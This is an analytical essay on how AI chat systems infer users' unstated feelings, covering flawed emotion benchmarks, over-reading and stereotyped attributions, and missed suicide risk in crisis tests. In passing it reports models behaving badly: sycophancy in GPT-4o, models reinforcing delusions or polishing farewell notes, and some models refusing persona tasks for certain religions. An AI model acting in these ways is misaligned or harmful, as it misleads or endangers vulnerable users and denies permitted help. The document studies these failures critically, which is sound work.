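Researchers have long had trouble keeping stated feelings out of "implicit" test items. EmotionQueen, an early test, includes one in which the user says they are anxious. Other examples reward a system for finding distress that the text barely supports. Chen and colleagues say a good reply to "I've been busy with work all day" asks whether the user feels overwhelmed, but the user could just as well be satisfied with a productive day.

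Even a well-made test item on implicit emotion usually tests only whether a model can identify the hidden emotion. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), which introduces a Chinese test called CUE-Bench, criticises earlier work for this and argues for relating what a speaker expresses to what they imply. That would help with the promotion message, in which the user describes a generous act and may also be hurt. A good reply has to respect the generosity even if it acknowledges the hurt.

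Bereavement usually makes people sad, and praise usually makes them proud. If the typical feeling is the correct answer for 80% of a test's items, a system that always gives the typical feeling scores 80% without learning anything about the individual. It would also be wrong about every user in the other 20%, and those users are the most likely to notice.

Items written by language models probably make this worse, because a model asked for a scene about fear tends to produce a typical one. GPT-4o wrote EmoScene's scenes, which are full of clammy palms, tense muscles and skipped heartbeats. Few people describe themselves like that when they ask a chatbot for help with a task like writing a card. For FACET, OpenAI's o3 drafted the first items, and Claude Sonnet 4 then produced most of a pool of more than 800, which psychologists filtered and revised. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the nine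 models tested. This probably didn't give it a large advantage, because the psychologists revised the items, but they could only choose among situations the models had generated.

Model judges can reward warm wording whether or not it fits the user. Researchers could test for this by submitting one fixed reply, such as "That sounds like a lot to carry. I'm here if you want to talk," for every item. If that reply gets a respectable score, the judge is measuring tone. GPT-4 both wrote EmotionQueen's items and scored the replies, so the same model's standard of empathy influenced the questions and the scores.

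Most of these tests also stop after one reply. The user never answers the system's questions, so a good question gets credit only if the judge likes it. A confident guess has an advantage because nobody corrects it.

The models in published tests are out of date. FACET's nine and CAREBench's six all have successors. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* includes slightly newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but developers have since replaced these too. Its 11 models score between 50.1 and 54.3, based on 200 conversations. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much older open model, scores 52.2, higher than GPT-5.4 at 50.2. Newer models may be no better at understanding people in conversation, but it seems at least as likely that an overall score with such a narrow range hides the differences between them.

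Today's models would probably do better on many of these tests, as they have on others. But disputed answer keys limit how much a better understanding of people can raise a score. If a third of the answers for hidden emotions are debatable, a model that understood people perfectly might still score around 70%, and a higher score could mean that it had learned the test designers' habits.

### A test that would avoid these faults

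A better test would use messages that people write for their own purposes. Volunteers who already use an assistant could agree in advance that researchers may sometimes ask about a message. Right after sending that message, and before seeing a reply, the volunteer would report what they felt, how strongly, and what they had wanted to happen. Unlike CAREBench's chatbot, these questions can't prompt people to put their feelings into the message, because they come after it.

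Readers would then mark any feeling stated in the message, and only the unmarked feelings would count towards the main score. To prevent a system from succeeding by guessing the typical feeling, the researchers would pair volunteers who had similar experiences but felt differently, such as two people who lost a job to a relative, one disappointed and one relieved. The system would have to give disappointment a higher probability for the first person than for the second. A system that always assumed disappointment would do no better than chance.

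Asking for probabilities also makes it possible to reward honest doubt. For each feeling, the penalty could be:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the system's probability, and o is 1 if the volunteer reported the feeling and 0 if not. Suppose that 70% of users who send one kind of message are disappointed. A system that always answers 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A less confident system that always answers 0.7 has a lower average penalty, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Human readers would also give probabilities for the same messages, which would show how much people could infer from them.

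The system could then ask the volunteer one question and revise its probabilities. The fall in the penalty would measure how useful the question was, and a question about the restaurant would reduce it only a little. The volunteer would rate the final reply without knowing whether it was the system's or the fixed warm reply. A system that infers feelings well but writes generic replies would then score well on inference and poorly on the reply.

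This would cost more than having a model write and mark the items, but not prohibitively more. Sun and colleagues spent about £9,000 on 1,000 writers and 2,500 observers' answers, a total that includes the pilot studies and the use of commercial models. Repeating the test would be the larger expense, because it would need new volunteers in several languages and fresh messages for each generation of models. The researchers would also have to keep the messages private to protect the volunteers and stop developers from training on the answers.

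## Attributing feelings the user does not have

Over-reading means attributing a feeling to the user that they do not have, or a stronger one than they have. The best-documented case is GPT-5.2 Instant, the most-used model in ChatGPT in early 2026. When OpenAI released the model's successor in March, it acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

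### The San Francisco reply

OpenAI illustrated the change with both models' replies to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user "you're not broken, and it's not just you". It then listed features of the city and some possible patterns in the user's dating, and added, "None of those mean you're unlovable."

The reply told the user they weren't broken or unlovable, though the user hadn't said they were. People expect remarks in a conversation to be relevant, and telling someone they aren't broken is relevant only if they might think they are. The reply therefore implied that the user felt something like shame and blamed themselves.

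The question supports much less than that. The user wants to find love and hasn't, and "can't" suggests they have tried more than once. Some frustration is plausible, but they could also be curious, or joking with a friend about the local dating scene. If the wording implies anything about blame, it suggests the user is not ashamed, because someone who mentions San Francisco probably suspects that the city is part of the problem.

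GPT-5.3 Instant's reply is only a partial improvement. It opens with the same reassurance, applied to people in general, that many struggle with dating in San Francisco and usually not because something is wrong with them. Near the end, it applies the reassurance to the user again with "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure." It also includes claims about what the user wants from relationships, including authenticity and depth.

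That last claim may have had some basis. The reply mentions that the user is about to move to New York, which isn't in the published question, so the model either had information from elsewhere or made up the move. If GPT-5.2 Instant had the same information, its reassurance may also have had more basis than the question provides.

Since the system has only the question to go on, a better reply would answer it without mentioning the user's self-esteem: "Part of it may be the city. Many people there work long hours or expect to move away in a year or two. Are you having trouble meeting people, or do things fade after a few dates?" Both published replies end with a similar question, which is probably their most useful part. The user's answer would help with the practical problem, and a user who does feel ashamed could say so.

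### Complaints before and after the change

Many users had noticed the problem before OpenAI described it. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people complained on Reddit of feeling "infantilized" when they only wanted information but ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac reported that the model's formulaic lines had become "the source of memes".

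OpenAI had already updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February to make its tone "more measured", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). After GPT-5.3 Instant, the company released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, promising "a more natural conversational tone" in its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). It changed the style again on 28 May, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

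The complaints continued in *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, where a user objected that the 28 May version "puts words into your mouth" and relied on patronising phrases such as "I understand why you think that way". In July, Grush (2026) made a related complaint about another company's models, writing in *I used to love Claude* that newer Claude models often misread his intent as more nefarious than it was. His complaint is about misread purpose rather than misread feeling, but either can make a user feel misjudged.

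These complaints show that some users still felt misread after March, but not how often this happened or whether it became less common. OpenAI published percentages for the fall in factual errors in GPT-5.3 Instant, but illustrated the change in tone with only one example, which it chose itself. A more informative measure would be how often each version offers unrequested reassurance in response to ordinary questions.

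### Why a model might over-read

**Training examples** are one likely cause of this error. People are more likely to write about a problem when it upsets them, so a model trained on their writing learns from an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people who have trouble dating are distressed about it. If 30% of the distressed people and 6% of the others each post about it online once, they will write 90 distressed posts and 42 calm ones. Distress then appears in 68% of the posts, although only 30% of the people are distressed. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than writing a post, so chatbot users probably include many more of the calm people.

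Datasets built to train empathetic systems can add to this bias. In EmpatheticDialogues, for example, every speaker started with an emotion word, so the dataset gives a model few examples of people who mention a problem but don't feel much about it. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models in their study labelled almost no posts neutral. People also over-read feelings. In crowd-enVENT, the readers all attributed sadness to someone who had felt nothing about a break-up.

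Developers have a reason to tolerate models that sometimes see distress where there is none, because failing to respond to a suicidal user is far worse than annoying a calm one. OpenAI tests its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long simulated conversations. If such tests penalise a model for missing distress but not for comforting someone who is fine, they will favour a model that comforts everyone. Most models in FACET tended to overrate the severity of a crisis when the signs conflicted, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show where the tendency came from.

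Reducing unneeded reassurance may make a model worse at responding to users who are in real distress. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by VentureBeat, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on tests about self-harm. The update changed many things, including how often the model refused requests, so this doesn't show that less reassurance made the model less safe. But it suggests that whenever developers adjust a model's tone, they should measure both how often it sees distress that isn't there and how often it misses distress that is. They could also let a model consider the possibility of a crisis without telling a calm user to take a breath.

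A model's own wording can lead it to overstate a mild feeling. In CAREBench, most models did worse when given their own exaggerated explanations as part of the story. This can't explain the San Francisco reply in quite the same way, because GPT-5.2 Instant answered without separate reasoning steps. But a language model also uses the beginning of its reply as context for the rest, so once GPT-5.2 Instant had written "you're not broken", it may have been more likely to add that the user wasn't unlovable.

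### Stereotypes about who feels what

A model can also wrongly infer a feeling from facts or assumptions about the user's group. Research on this has relied heavily on ISEAR, a 1990s survey in which about 3,000 people, mainly students, described situations that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame.

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models to name the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 ISEAR events, playing both a man and a woman. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. The gap was largest in Llama2-70b, which answered "anger" about five times as often when playing a man.

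One of the events was a serious argument "with a dear person". Llama2-7b answered "anger" when prompted to respond as a man and "sadness" when prompted to respond as a woman, with the explanation that a woman might feel a sense of loss or distance. The woman who described the argument had reported anger.

To check whether the differences matched what people had reported, the researchers limited Llama2-13b to the seven ISEAR emotions and compared its answers with the respondents' own labels.

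| Llama2-13b's answers | Playing a man | Playing a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Share of anger events it labelled "anger" | 93% | 49% |
| Share of its "anger" answers that were right | 51% | 81% |
| Share of sadness events it labelled "sadness" | 88% | 98% |
| Share of its "sadness" answers that were right | 85% | 46% |

When answering as a man, the model identified nearly all the events that had caused anger, but it also labeled many events that had caused other emotions as anger. When answering as a woman, it did the same with sadness. This comparison covered only one model, which is now very old.

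Even a small real difference between groups can produce a large error of this kind. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women feel angry after an argument, and everyone else feels sad. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each group will call every man angry and every woman sad. It turns a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100 and is wrong about 45% of the people in each group.

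Religion produced cruder stereotypes in some models. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), by Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, used the same events but gave seven models 19 identities, such as "devout Muslim", "cultural Catholic" and "non-religious". All the models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, whether devout, practising or only cultural. Llama3-8b often answered "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, when playing a Jewish person. Llama2-13b refused to answer 56% of the time as a Jewish person and 32% of the time as a Muslim, but almost never as a non-religious person. GPT-4o never refused and, apart from Buddhism, showed only small differences between religions, so these stereotypes are not inevitable.

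*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur et al., 2025) tested how nationality affects the emotions that four fairly small models attribute to people, using 110 countries. The models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to people from Africa. When the event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama3.2-3B answered "shame" as a Chinese person, citing Confucian values, and "anxiety" as an American. A system that made the same inference about a Chinese user who was simply angry about the house would respond to shame the user did not feel.

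*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) reports a test of six models on 5,250 events from 15 countries. The models' accuracy varied by country, and they correctly identified anger 66% of the time for Malawi but only 33% for Sweden. They did well on sadness almost everywhere, but a model can do that by answering "sadness" too often, and these models often mistook anger, disgust and shame for sadness. Mistral found 95% of the sad events, but many of its "sadness" answers were wrong.

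Telling a model to adopt the writer's nationality didn't reliably improve its accuracy. The country an account came from affected accuracy more than the nationality the model adopted, and accounts from China and Zambia were difficult for every model. GPT-4o averaged about 75% accuracy overall but only 62% on accounts from the hardest countries. When it played a Chinese person, it still got only 67% of the Chinese accounts right.

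All these experiments told the model to *be* someone from the group, which may invite caricature, whereas a dialogue system has to infer what somebody else feels. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this. The study told four models the user's age, gender and culture, in 315 combinations, and hid the emotion words in 300 ISEAR accounts. Telling the models that the user was male or female changed the average intensity of the predicted anger by about 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

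That is encouraging, but errors such as too much anger in one story and too little in another can cancel out in an average. When the models could answer with any word, they matched the respondents' own emotion only 12% to 18% of the time. The replies also still differed by group. In Llama-3-70B's replies to users from Confucian cultures, "filial" and "piety" were among the most distinctive words.

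All five studies used ISEAR, so they are not fully independent. Every event in that dataset caused an emotion, so none of the studies could show whether a model attributes feelings to people who have none. They still give developers a simple check, which is to send the promotion message twice, changing only the user's gender or nationality, and see whether the system finds anger in one version and sadness in the other. Such a difference would come from the group label.

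### What over-reading does to people

The evidence is strongest for irritation and lost trust. Users have complained publicly, some say they left, and the model's developer agreed there was a problem. But the people who post complaints are not a random sample, and their posts don't show whether they objected to a wrong inference or an irritating style. Some of the anger may also be about change itself. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can cause a backlash.

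**Condescension** is a different harm, because a reply can be condescending even when the inference is right. A user who is anxious about a tax form may still resent being told "Stop. Take a breath," which implies they can't manage their own feelings when they have asked a sensible question about the form. The word "infantilized" in the Reddit complaints suggests that some people experienced the replies this way, but complaints can't show how many others found the same lines kind.

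A wrong label could also change how the user understands the event. If a system tells the user in the promotion example that they must feel betrayed, it implies that their sister did something wrong. A user who had felt only vague discomfort might start looking for ways she had betrayed them.

Some older experiments make this plausible. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students pictures of women while playing fake heartbeats that the students believed were their own. They rated a picture as more attractive if the heartbeat had changed while they were looking at it. Valins suspected that they had searched the picture for something to explain their supposed reaction. In 2016 Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues had people read a story aloud while software secretly made their voice sound, for example, happier or sadder in their headphones. Most didn't notice, and their mood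 tended to shift to match the altered voice.

This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because people have much more reason to believe their own heartbeat or voice than a program that has read two sentences about their life. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive a reply that named the feeling they had reported, a different feeling or no feeling, then ask them a week later what they had felt and whom they blamed. If the wrong label had an effect, the later answers of people who received it would shift towards it.

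The evidence is weakest for **validating a grievance the user did not hold**. GPT-5.2 Instant came close to this when the San Francisco user asked about their luck in the city. It asked whether they were "surrounded by people who aren't wired for the kind of love you want", which suggested that other people might be the problem.

A model that tends to agree with its users could make this worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it relied too much on short-term feedback when updating that model, which became "overly supportive but disingenuous". Sycophancy normally means supporting a view the user already has, so the episode doesn't show a model inventing a grievance. But a system could suggest that a user resents their sister, get a polite "maybe a bit" in reply, and then support the resentment as if it were the user's own view.

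### When a wrong guess can help

A wrong guess can still be helpful. If the system writes, "I wonder if part of you was disappointed," the user may reply, "Not at all, I was dreading the hours." The reply reveals the user's relief and the reason for it, and the user may find it easier to correct a guess than to answer "How do you feel?" Counsellors rely on this when they offer a reflection.

One user asks for the same thing in *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a post on OpenAI's forum. They complain that the model presents its concerns as a verdict on their reasoning, and would prefer it to admit that it may have misunderstood and offer "a tentative interpretation". This is one person's preference, and it concerns disagreements more than feelings. Tentative wording can also become an irritating formula. The user who gave up on GPT-5.5 Instant complained of "extreme hedging".

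The benefit also depends on the user correcting a wrong guess. A confident person who knows they are relieved will probably correct it. Someone who is unsure what they feel, or who assumes the system knows better, may accept it, and a wrong label is also most likely to influence such a person. Softening the guess may not be enough for them, and an open question may be safer.

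## Missing distress the user does not state

A dialogue system misses distress when it fails to notice or act on distress that the user's account implies. This can do far more harm than the unwanted reassurance that ChatGPT users complained about, because a suicidal user who gets only a brisk, helpful answer may be left in danger.

The best-known example comes from Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. A user says they have just lost their job, then asks what looks like a factual question about a city. A tourist might ask the same question, but after the news about the job, it could also come from someone who is thinking about suicide. GPT-4o supplied only the facts, according to Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*.

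### Why the signs are easy to miss

Neither half of that message is alarming by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and that people at risk are three times as likely as others to have recently lost a job and five times as likely to ask the factual question. If the two clues were independent, they would raise the risk from 0.1% to about 1.5%. But people seldom put those two things in one message without a reason, so the pair might be 100 times as common among people at risk, which would raise the risk to about 9%.

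Most of the evidence is therefore in the connection between the facts, so a system that checks each sentence for alarming words will miss it. The system has to infer why the user mentioned the job at all. Even if the risk is 9%, about ten of every eleven people who send such a message are not at risk, and some may just have time to explore the city.

*CARE Pilot Study Methodology*, from the journaling app maker Rosebud, describes a test that gave 22 models the same case and four other prompts, and reports failures in all of them. Five prompts are too few to rank models. The case is also now well known enough that a developer could have trained a model on it, so a good answer is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar case.

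In a longer conversation, the facts that suggest distress may be many messages apart. A user might mention poor sleep at the start, cancelled plans ten minutes later, and being a burden to everyone near the end. Each remark is common, and each reply may be reasonable on its own. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of nine models in which concerning behavior tended to build up over several replies. Validation and reassurance that looked supportive could reinforce whatever made the simulated user vulnerable. Intervening early reduced the problem over the next five exchanges, so missing a sign early may do more harm than missing one late.

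A sign of distress can also appear in an ordinary task. Someone who asks for help making a goodbye letter sound warmer may be retiring or emigrating, or may be suicidal. Because the request is about wording, the system may not consider why the user needs the letter, which is where the evidence of distress would be.

### Stated and implied risk

In *Between Help and Harm* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues selected 2,252 messages from about 239,000 in public mental health datasets. They defined six categories of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and acute anxiety, and gave 2,046 of the messages to five models. A language model then rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that psychologists helped design.

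The five models were generally reliable when users explicitly disclosed a crisis. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them noticeably more often. All five responded poorly to indirect or ambiguous signs of a crisis and relied on stock replies.

This study may understate the problem with implied distress. Its categories mostly describe what users put into words. The one for suicidal ideation, for example, covers a user who "expresses thoughts about wanting to die". Four experts labelled 206 messages to check the method, but GPT-4o-mini labelled the 2,046 used in the test. If GPT-4o-mini missed the distress in a message, it could have mislabelled that message. The models being tested also received each message without any earlier conversation, so the study couldn't test signs that build up over time.

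mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) introduced a test that does use longer conversations. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the company used them to evaluate six models. Trained clinicians scored the replies.

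GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score and that GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harmful replies but was not always proactive enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the risk was obvious but was weaker on subtle early signs. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking matters less than the pattern, which agrees with the JMIR study. AI companies pay mpathic to improve how their models handle such conversations, so mpathic has a commercial interest in finding that the models still need work.

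The models did worst on eating disorders, where their scores clustered around a neutral baseline. Signs of these disorders often look like dieting, discipline or an interest in health, which people tend to praise. A user may feel proud of how little they eat, and a system could correctly infer that pride, congratulate them, and miss the illness.

### Distress inside a task

In August, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published the largest of these evaluations. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 artificial users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

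Transluce found substantial progress on overt harm. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios.

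Missed detection can't be the whole explanation, however. Axios also reports that a single reply increasingly contains both help and harm, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the material the user asked for. A model that mentions a crisis line has picked up enough to do so, but that inference didn't change how it handled the request. If the model only polishes the note, the reply alone doesn't show whether the failure was in the inference or in the decision.

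Some of this help is also legitimate. Novelists and people who have lost someone to suicide write about it, which is why Transluce calls creative writing a gray area. Refusing every such request would mean inferring distress in many users who aren't distressed. A system could instead ask, "Is any of this close to what you're going through?", which a novelist could answer in a few seconds.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

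*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, is the clearest attempt to separate failure to infer distress from failure to act on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. For each conversation, a model drafted criteria for a good reply and a clinician revised them, producing 6,901 criteria in all. The researchers ran each of 25 models three times, and a panel of three language models judged which criteria each final reply met. The panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

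The table gives the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. The best score in each row may come from a different model.

| What the criteria asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer suitable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
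| Take steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that the system isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The 25 models were much better at recognising distress than at reducing it. In 36,337 conversations, a model met every criterion for recognition, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) it missed at least one criterion about sources of help. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

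Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing action and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though often a generic or incomplete one. The other 5.5% offered none. Since an action was missing in 35.3% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis, about 2% of those conversations offered no route to human help. In another 12.5% of the sample, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, where a user in trouble would be most likely to look.

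Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could do better by showing 22 models one of their own replies next to a clinician's reply that met a criterion theirs had missed. For criteria that made up 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify which reply met the criterion when told what it was, but did not choose the clinician's reply as the better message. When the missing action concerned sources of help, 39.4% of the models' written explanations gave reasons for leaving it out. So better inference alone probably wouldn't fix most of these replies. The clinicians' standard could also be too demanding in some cases, which this experiment can't settle.

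The recognition scores also need careful reading, because clinicians agreed on only 75.1% of the recognition criteria, the lowest rate among the seven criteria groups. Rein and colleagues think some clinicians wanted the reply to acknowledge the distress explicitly, while others accepted a reply that acted on the distress without mentioning it. A model that infers danger and adjusts its answer without saying why could therefore lose recognition marks.

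Longer replies also tended to score higher. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice the 320 typical of the models tested. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. Adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh, but the researchers warn that this may overcorrect, because a safety plan takes space.

Only 165 of the 718 conversations in DistressBench (23%) leave the distress implicit, which is its main limitation for studying unstated distress. It is therefore good evidence that models often fail to act fully on distress they recognise, but weaker evidence about whether they recognise distress the user does not state. In FACET, most models made the opposite mistake and overrated the severity of a crisis when the signs conflicted.

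### What simulated users leave out

Simulations let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. The researchers also know what is wrong with each simulated user because they decided it, whereas with a real transcript, nobody may ever find out why the person asked.

DistressBench fixes the user's messages in advance, which makes its conversations less realistic. The user continues in the same way whether the model has asked a thoughtful question or ignored them. A real person might open up after the question, or leave. Nearly all its longer conversations have exactly three user messages, which leaves little room for signs of distress to accumulate. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, 18 had at least one serious fault by the end. However, the testers were trying to cause faults, and they used a single model.

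Transluce's artificial users respond to what the model writes, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations to make them more lifelike. But a language model playing a suicidal user may still give clearer hints than a person who is ashamed and half hoping that nobody notices. Many of the users were also deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real conversations go wrong.

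Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoid artificial wording in their test, DelusionEval, by having models continue from real transcripts in which people reported psychological harm from a chatbot. However, the transcripts come only from conversations that went badly.

Transluce and DistressBench also concentrate on people in crisis, so they provide little evidence about systems inferring distress where there is none. To measure both this error and missed distress, researchers would need matched conversations, such as the same factual question asked by someone who has lost a job and by someone planning a day out.

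### Why most alarms are false

Serious distress is rare among the people who use a general assistant, and this limits what even a good detector can do. The following numbers are illustrative. In a million conversations, suppose that 0.1% of the users, or 1,000 people, are in serious distress. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

- people in distress whom it finds: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
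- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
- share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

The detector raises about 22 false alarms for every person it finds, and it still misses 100 people. Raising the catch rate to 99% would find 90 more of them but increase the share of correct flags to only 4.7%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would increase that share to 31%. On a crisis service where 10% of users are in serious distress, 83% of the original detector's flags would be correct, so a developer can't assume that a detector's record on one service will hold on another.

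A high overall catch rate can also hide poor performance on implied distress. If 800 of the 1,000 people state their distress and 200 only imply it, a detector that finds 784 of the first group and 116 of the second catches 90% overall but misses 42% of the second group.

When only 4% of flags are right, responding drastically to each one would be a mistake. Ending the conversation, or contacting someone on the user's behalf, would disrupt the lives of about 20,000 people to reach 900. A question would barely inconvenience the people flagged wrongly. To the user who lost their job, the system could write, "I'm sorry about your job. Are you having any thoughts of ending your life, or is this for something else?" It can wait for the reply before supplying the facts, which would delay a tourist only slightly.

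The answer also gives the system a much better basis for deciding what to do next. Suppose that 70% of the people in distress confirm it when asked, and that 2% of the others give an answer that sounds like a yes. Then 630 of the 900 people in distress and about 400 of the 19,980 others remain flagged, so about 61% of the remaining flags are correct. The system can then reasonably set the original request aside and focus on getting the person to human help.

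The other 270 people in distress said no or said nothing. A denial should therefore lower the system's estimate but not rule out distress, and the system can still mention a crisis line and decline the part of the request that could be dangerous. Asking a question is more suitable when the evidence is uncertain. If someone says they are about to hurt themselves, the system should urge them to contact emergency help immediately. The promotion message calls for none of these steps, because losing a job to a sister disappoints many people but is rarely dangerous.

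### What developers do

Developers train the main model to respond well, and some add a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and estimates whether the user is in crisis. Anthropic told Axios that it uses both, and that its classifiers show users sources of support in real time. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on its answer. This is a sensible use of an unreliable detector, because a calm user sent to the slower model by mistake loses only a little time.

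The most visible measure is a banner with the details of a crisis service. Transluce found that, apart from these banners, models were not generally safer in the developers' own chatbot apps than when other companies' software accessed them directly. The system must also detect a risk before it shows a banner. Moen cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts.

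A filter can also respond to the wrong sign. In tests by Rein and colleagues, the model Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, including 34.2% of those at conversations in which the user's agitation escalated but only 0.8% of those at conversations about planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and the figure fell to 1.7% for the next version. The filter seems to have reacted more to how upset the user sounded than to how much danger they were in. It would be of little use to someone who implies distress in a calm, factual message.

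Human reviewers can judge a whole conversation, but there are too many conversations to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. For every million conversations, the illustrative detector would raise 20,880 flags, which would take 1,044 hours to read at three minutes each, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week.

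Developers are also starting to test conversations that aren't emergencies. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts and acknowledged that most evaluations had focused on emergencies. Everyday conversations matter for detection because most false alarms occur in them, and a user may first hint at distress there.

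### What companion-chatbot laws require

Two US state laws now require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, according to Moen. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

As enacted, New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses to the companion, and to refer that user to a crisis service. California's law requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include a referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts.

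Both laws tie the referral to something the user expresses, and neither explicitly mentions distress that the user only implies. A regulator could argue that people can express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and a user who says everyone would be better off without them has probably done so. That argument is much harder to make about a user who mentions losing a job and asks a factual question. An operator could arguably comply with both laws and still miss every such case.

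The laws may not cover the assistant such a person is using, either. They apply to companion chatbots, and whether a general assistant counts as one depends on how it behaves and how a court reads the definition. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That total will include false alarms and leave out users whose distress the system missed.
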